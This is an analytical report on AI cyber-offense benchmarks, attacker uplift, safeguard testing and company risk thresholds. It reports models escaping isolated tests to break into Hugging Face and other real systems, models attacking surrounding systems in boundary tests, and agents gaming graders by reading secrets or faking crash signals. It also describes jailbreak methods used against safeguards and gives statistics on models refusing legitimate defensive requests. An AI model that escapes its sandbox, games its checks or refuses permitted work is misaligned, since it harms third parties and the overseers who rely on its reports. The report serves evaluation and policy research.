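Mythos Preview also improved reliability, which is part of weaponization. Public exploits for one of the flaws, CVE-2023-6702, worked only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the model's exploit worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee had discussed with an earlier exploit's developer and dismissed as too complex.

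Lee and Brumley object that a pass-or-fail score like ExploitGym's can't show where a model stopped, and that turning off protections changes the skill being measured. They accept that ExploitGym's success check is better for counting how many flaws lead to any code execution. ExploitBench is more useful for deciding where a stage rule should set the limit, but it covers only one unusually well-defended piece of software, so ExploitGym is better for judging how widely the results apply.

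### When finding is the harder part

CyberGym, an older benchmark with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, mainly measures whether an agent can reproduce a flaw, though it is often treated as a test of finding flaws. The agent gets a description of the flaw and has to make the program crash. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. Part of that difference comes from the choice of targets, because ExploitGym takes many of its ordinary programs from CyberGym but adds V8 and the Linux kernel, which are harder.

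MobileCyBench tests agents without telling them what is wrong with the apps. Zhang and colleagues gave five agents two attempts of two hours each at the same 13 Android apps. They wrote 495 automatic checks for security violations, such as an app letting one user read another's files. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol without the apps' source code, caused at least one violation in 53.8% of the apps when it could install a malicious app on the victim's phone. It did so in 16.7% when it worked remotely through an ordinary account.

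Giving the agents the source code raised the success rate across all five only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but they exploited 17 different vulnerabilities instead of 12. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, and maintainers have confirmed 12 of them.

Success in MobileCyBench requires both finding and exploiting a flaw, so its scores don't measure the two skills separately. For many of these flaws, the distinction hardly matters. Exploiting the Home Assistant flaw, for example, took only a false location update, so a rule that allows finding flaws but blocks exploiting them would withhold much less there than it would for a flaw in V8.

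*ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where working out the flaw is the harder part. It uses 80 test systems with flaws that arise from how several components communicate, for example when two servers place the end of a message at different points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of five models, succeeded in 48.8% of them with step-by-step guidance, but in only 12.5% when given just the goal and the points of access. For flaws like these, explaining what is wrong may give an attacker most of what they need, even if the assistant refuses to write the exploit.

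### Tests of whole intrusions

A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI agents can practice attacks. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested two parts of an intrusion separately. Agents first looked for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. In a separate test, they started from a point of entry and tried to spread through eight company-like networks with 156 machines. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with Codex, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

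With more concrete hints, such as the flaws' locations and types, the system's success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Some of its failures therefore came from not knowing where to look, but it still failed at most tasks with this help. The system did not need a new exploit at every step, because moving through a network also involves reusing passwords and finding routes between machines. A block on attacking live systems would stop that work, but a block on writing exploits wouldn't.

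These scores already look outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute previously used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which had a 32-step attack chain. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that went through a security review and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards turned off.

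GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in 11 attempts before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

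A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model could get through a well-monitored company's network unnoticed, but much stronger evidence that the best models can now complete every step of an intrusion by themselves.

Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, also found a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber tests use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

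### The newest scores

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench in September, less than four months after the benchmark appeared. The table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column shows results on a test OpenAI built from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 newer V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
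| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

ExploitBench is saturated, so it can no longer show whether a newer model is better. Zero Energy separates the two Astra models only by time and cost, and CyberGym scores have little room left to rise. ExploitGym and the medium FrontierCyber tasks still distinguish between models.

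OpenAI built its newer test because it worried that GPT-6 Astra might have learned about the 41 old flaws during training. The drop from 100% to 39.0% is consistent with that worry but doesn't prove it, because the new test also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model also used two zero-days that nobody had pointed out to it. Those cannot have come from memory.

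Limits on time and turns affect the scores too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer flaws, and 11.5% with fewer limits. OpenAI ran its two models on ExploitGym without a time limit, so GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% isn't directly comparable to Mythos Preview's 17% under a two-hour limit. OpenAI says the limit made little difference to its own models, though.

### How fast the gap is closing

In May 2026, public models could trigger many V8 flaws but almost never turn them into working exploits. If a company had let ordinary users produce crashes, the model's limited ability would have kept most of them from going further. By September, a model on general release could exploit every flaw in the same set, and only its safeguards kept ordinary users from using that ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to refuse, by default, to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. With such a model, a stage rule has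 to withhold more ability from users than it did in May, and a failure of the safeguards matters more.

Anthropic's models followed a similar path. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In July, it found that Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was still "substantially behind Mythos 5 in its ability to exploit them". Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. By September, Opus 5.5 had matched Mythos 5.1, so the gap in the Opus line lasted about two months after Anthropic described it.

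On May 22, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months. Anthropic released one, Fable 5, to the public less than three weeks later, on June 9. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with safeguards that block requests for exploits.

On a wider range of software, a gap remains between finding a flaw and exploiting it. GPT-6 Astra failed on more than half of ExploitGym's tasks even though it started with an input that triggered the flaw. Nobody knows how many of these failures reflect the model's limits and how many come from flaws that are impossible to exploit, so the score could stop rising well below 100%.

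The time between a proof and an exploit has also shrunk, at least when a model succeeds. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview took an average of 55 minutes on the tasks it solved, and GPT-5.5 took 50 minutes at a cost of about $23. The two-hour limit capped those averages, and the usual protections were off. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports a more realistic example, in which Mythos wrote an exploit for a disclosed Windows kernel flaw in 31 minutes. The professional exploit developers Ablon and Bogart studied needed a median of 22 days per exploit, though they were working on zero-days.

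One exploit for one Windows flaw can't show how long exploits typically take to build, but it weakens the argument that an assistant can safely provide a proof of concept because turning it into an attack still takes weeks of skilled work. That argument now holds only if the person asking has no access to a model that can do that work.

### Refusals and cheating

A refused task counts as a failure, so readers can't tell from a score alone whether a model refused or lacked the skill. Wang and colleagues ran the ExploitGym tests to measure skill, but still counted 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. In MobileCyBench, refusals probably lowered the two Claude agents' scores, but the amount is unknown because the agents might have failed those tasks anyway.

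Giving up early causes a similar problem. Opus 4.7 solved only seven ExploitGym tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. A company that mistook this for a lack of skill might loosen its safeguards, and customers might then get much further by telling the model to keep trying.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's default filters turned back on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to zero. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got past preliminary exploration. The researchers used their ordinary instructions and didn't try to disguise the request, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who did. It also doesn't show how many harmless requests the filters block.

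An agent can also pass a test without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. In early versions of ExploitBench, an agent could read the grader's secrets from disk or fake the signal of a crash, and Lee and Brumley closed both loopholes. ExploitGym relies on AI judges to catch agents that use the wrong flaw. When two experts checked 58 successes, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. One based on Claude agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that used unrelated flaws. Anthropic used only the Claude judge for its runs of Mythos Preview, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

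### When the models left the test

In July 2026, a test using ExploitGym led to a real break-in. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to be isolated. According to SecureWorld, the models used a zero-day in an internal tool to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the benchmark's answers, and broke into the company's systems to get them. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts.

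Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had reached real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left them with internet access. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reports that these models took other people's login details, planted malware in real code repositories and searched the internet for poorly protected systems. They too were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

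Security experts told Axios that the companies could have prevented both incidents with better test environments. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said that when safety depends entirely on the environment holding, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model." He is right about what failed first, but he plays down the models' part. They had permission to attack a test target, but they attacked other systems without the owners' permission.

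OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to improve isolation and monitoring. It says later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But companies have to remove such safeguards to measure a model's full skill, so poor isolation does the most damage in the most informative tests.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models stay within bounds, giving them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, according to *Path to Astra*, or 48.2%, according to the launch announcement two days later. Both accounts report that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that not failing such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

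No rule separating finding from exploiting would have prevented these incidents, because the testers wanted the models to write exploits. The models needed a limit on which systems they could access, and an environment that enforced it. The same applies to red teams with verified access. A customer who runs a permissive model in a badly isolated test environment could put somebody else's systems at risk, even if the customer and the test are legitimate.

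## Measuring what attackers gain and what defenders lose

A high score on a security benchmark doesn't by itself mean that a model helps attackers, because they may already have another model that does just as well. To measure what one model adds, researchers have to compare two results:

Attacker uplift = success rate with the model as released − success rate with the best alternative

An attacker who gets a new model still has all their old tools, so the first figure should measure the model and those tools together. For time and money, the subtraction is reversed because the gain is the hours or dollars the new model saves.

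Uplift can vary greatly between kinds of work. The table compares Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best publicly available model before Fable 5.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
| Cause a crash in open-source software without clues about the flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
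| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better than its comparison model at reproducing flaws but far better at exploiting them. Comparing it instead with GPT-5.5, which scored 81.8% on CyberGym, would reduce the gap in reproducing flaws to two points. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so it doesn't show how often either model could attack a real browser.

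The same model can help some people much more than others. An expert who could have written the exploit anyway may save a week, while a novice who would certainly have failed may now sometimes succeed. Averaging results across experts and novices would hide this difference.

The alternative has to be something attackers can actually use. A rival's model counts, but the comparison has to include its safeguards and the effort it takes to get around them. Scanners and public exploits also count.

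Testers also have to choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Turning them off shows what an attacker would gain from stealing the model or from a jailbreak that unlocked everything. If testers leave the safeguards on and try as hard to get past them as an attacker would, the results show what an attacker could do with an ordinary account.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. An assistant, A, can find all of them and build a working exploit for half. The best alternative, B, can find 600 and build an exploit for a tenth of any flaws it is given. These numbers are invented.

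Before any fixes, an attacker with full use of A could exploit 500 flaws, and one with only B could exploit 60, so A's uplift is 440 flaws. If A's developer blocks exploits but allows finding, the attacker can find all 1,000 flaws with A and exploit 100 of them with B, which reduces the uplift to 40. A test of finding alone would still show an uplift of 400, so it matters whether a test covers one step or the whole chain.

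Defenders look for the flaws too. Assume they fix half of what they find before attackers get to it, and are equally likely to fix easy and hard flaws. When A refuses, every attacker switches to B, but defenders give up on half their searches.

| Rule for A | Flaws fixed | Flaws exploited | Total exploited once an open-weight model matches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Block exploits only | 500 | 50 | 250 |
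| Block finding too | 150 | 45 | 425 |
| Block only what rivals cannot do | 300 | 30 | 350 |

If A blocks only exploits, defenders find every flaw and fix 500, and attackers use B to exploit a tenth of the rest. If A also blocks finding flaws, defenders find 300 with B and fix 150. Attackers find 600, of which 450 are still open, and exploit 45. Compared with blocking exploits alone, this prevents five attacks but leaves 350 more flaws unfixed.

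The uplift rule, in the last row, allows the fewest attacks at first. A helps with the 600 flaws that B could also find, so defenders don't have to switch, and they fix 300. But nobody finds the other 400, which are still there when an open-weight model catches up with A and lets attackers exploit half of all unfixed flaws. At that point A's uplift is zero under every rule, although A hasn't changed.

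Blocking exploits only delays 200 attacks unless defenders use the time to fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining 500 flaws before the open-weight model arrives, the final number of attacks drops from 250 to 150.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If defenders never gave up after a refusal, blocking finding would have the same results as the uplift rule, because both would leave everyone with what B already offers. Allowing people to find flaws would make little difference if defenders fixed only one in eight of the flaws they found, which is about the share of Anthropic's open-source reports with a known patch in November. The final totals for the three rules would then be roughly 440, 480 and 460.

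### What trials with people found

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges, half of them using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half working without AI. The challenges included three attacks that participants had to carry out from start to finish.

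Most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may have helped them more with getting started than with the rest.

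Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, but the trial wasn't designed to measure how many attacks they prevented. The control group had no AI, whereas a company that wants to know what its own model adds would need a control group that uses a rival's model.

The results soon became outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no real security knowledge. The human participants had eight hours. Opus 4.6 had already been out for almost four months when RAND published the human trial in May 2026.

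The researchers conclude that people without security expertise can now do what almost nobody in the trial could. That is a reasonable inference, though the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not repeat the trial with novices. The targets were also passive, and the researchers recommend adding defenders who can notice an attack and respond, which would make such tests more realistic but much more expensive.

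A comparison by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite about who benefits. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them competed for three days on 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled ones did worse. However, Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the advantage was smaller among the top 5%, where teams with AI solved challenges at 1.7 times the rate of the others, compared with 3.2 times overall.

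These teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the ones that brought agents may have been better to begin with. RAND's estimates for novices are also uncertain, so the two studies don't settle whether novices or experts gain more.

### Tests with the safeguards on

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so comparing them shows what the safeguards take away. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Mythos Preview had needed about 60 turns to control memory inside V8's sandbox, so most of the blocks probably came before the model had built much of an exploit. Because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to that model.

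That conclusion holds only as long as the safeguards work. To test them, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into pieces and go back a step whenever it was blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short attack tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards.

Anthropic chose tasks that models like Opus 4.7 can usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but it measures little uplift, because someone who can't get Fable 5 to do one of these tasks can more often than not get Opus 4.8 to do it. The result matters mainly if the safeguards work as well on harder tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do.

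People did better than the automated attacker in some respects. In interim results, testers from AISI had a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack from it, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task from start to finish.

Another team, Trajectory Labs, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The team took five days to adapt its method to the final version. In a public contest against similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each on a single task, though participants couldn't fully automate their attacks.

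Uplift calculations should include the work of building a jailbreak. Five days of expert effort would deter most novices but matter little to a state, especially if the same jailbreak worked on many targets.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the refusal rate depends on which jailbreaks are in the test, and an attacker can try again after a refusal.

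### Harmless requests that get blocked

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions with a handover at under 5%, but this is not a false-positive rate because it includes correct blocks.

Published rates of refusing or blocking harmless requests range from almost zero to more than a third. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the developer interface and 0.49% in the Claude app. A June 2026 test by seconds0 found that Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%).

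Both results could be right. Anthropic used prompts from 16 policy areas and tested Fable 5 with the handover switched on, so a question that Opus 4.8 answered would presumably not count as a refusal. The other test counted blocks by the classifier. It also reflects a single point in time, and Anthropic can adjust a classifier without changing the model.

The way testers count blocked questions can change a model's ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell to 55.56% and 94th place when blocked questions counted as failures. The safeguards for biology and chemistry probably caused much of this drop, so it doesn't measure what security workers lose.

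*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refused requests from defenders. They refused 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure, 34.3% of those to analyze malware and 22.7% of those to assess vulnerabilities. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones, even when the purpose was defensive.

Defenders who said they had authorization got more refusals. The study suggests that models treat such statements as a sign of a jailbreak. For a company with an authorization rule, an honest explanation in the prompt therefore can't replace verified access and may even make a refusal more likely.

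When an assistant refuses, defenders also lose only the help it would have given them, and there is less evidence on how much that is. In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight PhD students fixed flaws with and without an AI model. With it, they took an average of 13.8 minutes and passed 50% of the security tests, compared with 15.6 minutes and 44% without it. Eight people are too few to tell whether either difference is real, and the pilot was mainly meant to check the setup for a larger study.

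### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most capable ones that anyone can run without restrictions, so their progress largely determines how long a limit on a closed model is useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on October 16, 2026, that they were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models of March or April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the estimate doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

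AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In 2025 the institute measured a gap of six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jump that Mythos Preview made.

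The two estimates use different tests and models, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean the gap widened. If a lag of six to seven months continued, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear around March or April 2027.

Open-weight models come with little protection against misuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied when asked again. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

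An open-weight model can already produce one important kind of exploit, the kind built from security fixes that are public in the source code but have not yet reached users. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A closed assistant that did the same for $100 would save an attacker $900 per exploit, which wouldn't matter much to a well-funded ransomware group.

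In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that the dispute about access to Mythos no longer matters because open-weight models have advanced. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A half-year lead over open-weight models can be valuable if defenders use it. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and expects it to be brief.

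### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies set thresholds in advance for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are based on what the model can do, and others on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The difference matters once competing models have similar abilities, because a new model may then meet the first kind of threshold while adding little for an attacker.

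OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could introduce new pathways, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs these safeguards during development.

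OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This tests the model's own capability, so a model that met the definition would remain Critical even if other models could do the same.

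OpenAI rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and by September 1 it had concluded that the model met that threshold. It released the model publicly two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating therefore doesn't prevent a release if OpenAI considers the safeguards strong enough.

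Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is closer to an uplift test. It describes the danger as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This is closer to measuring uplift because a model can't do much to lower a barrier that another model has already removed.

Anthropic defines two tiers. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods, but large operations still require people. In Tier 2, it runs whole operations by itself and develops new attack methods. Neither definition refers to rival models, so both measure capability. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but considered it strong enough to justify the additional safeguards on Fable 5.

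Google DeepMind's framework has used the word "uplift" in the name of its cyber threshold. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the threshold if it could reduce the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. A company applying this test must compare against what attacks cost before, but it could choose an old baseline that no longer reflects what attackers have.

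A capability threshold is easier to apply because it needs no information about competitors, but it can require strict limits even when those limits no longer keep anything from attackers. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

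The thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, applies the idea of uplift to jailbreaks, or ways around a safeguard, and scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
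|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The total determines a level from 0 (informational only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

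Capability gain outweighs the other axes, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets level 0 regardless of anything else. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same output would therefore have rated as serious in December 2021 but rates zero now that every scanner detects the flaw.

The rating therefore falls if the flaw becomes well known but rises if the jailbreak does, as long as the jailbreak still gives attackers something new.

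The results in Amazon's June report would probably rate zero too, because weaker models could reproduce them. But an assessor has to judge what a jailbreak makes possible, often from only a few examples of its use.

A company also has an interest in a low rating for its own product. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, recommends that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks in one place and assess their severity itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet AI companies every month to track whether attackers or safeguards are ahead.

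### Where an uplift rule runs into trouble

An uplift rule needs a new measurement whenever a rival releases a model. The baseline, which is what attackers can do without the assistant, rarely falls because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, though a company can withdraw a closed one.

Nobody knows in advance which flaws a rival could find, but a company could estimate this by running other models on a sample of the same code. If those models missed a flaw, they might still find it with a larger budget. In ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well after the two-hour limit. An attacker can also run a cheap open-weight model hundreds of times.

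Companies can also end up giving one another an excuse to allow exploits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies' assistants could each exploit half of a set of flaws, while the best open-weight model could exploit a tenth. As long as both companies block exploits, either would give attackers 40 percentage points of uplift by removing its block. Once one does, the other can remove its own and correctly report zero uplift. If each company ignores the other's safeguards when choosing a baseline, both can report zero from the start.

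One remedy is to compare each closed model only with tools that no company can withdraw, such as open-weight models and published exploits. Two equally capable companies would then each measure 40 points, regardless of what the other did. But a company might keep blocking requests that a rival already answers for everyone, which would annoy defenders and barely slow attackers.

### What an evaluation report should state

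A reader who wants to judge a rule needs enough detail to redo the subtraction with a different baseline. The table lists what a report should state and the mistake each item helps avoid.

| What to state | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Who did the task, with what skill and how much time | Applying a result for experts to novices, or the reverse |
| Which rival models and tools were the baseline, with versions and dates | Treating an old comparison as current |
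| Whether safeguards were on, for the model and its rivals | Confusing what a model can do with what a user can get |
| Who tried to get past the safeguards, and for how long | Mistaking a short or half-hearted test for strong protection |
| Which steps the test covered, and whether anyone defended the target | Treating success at one step as a completed attack |
| Success rate, time and cost, with the number of attempts | Missing uplift that comes as speed or savings |
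| Share of harmless security requests blocked, and whether a handover counts | Judging the cost to defenders from an average over all users |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes much of this, such as the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and how long outside testers worked on them. But it compares Mythos 5 mostly with Anthropic's earlier models. Its rate of needless refusals also combines 16 policy areas, so readers can't tell how often Fable 5 stops a maintainer from fixing a flaw.
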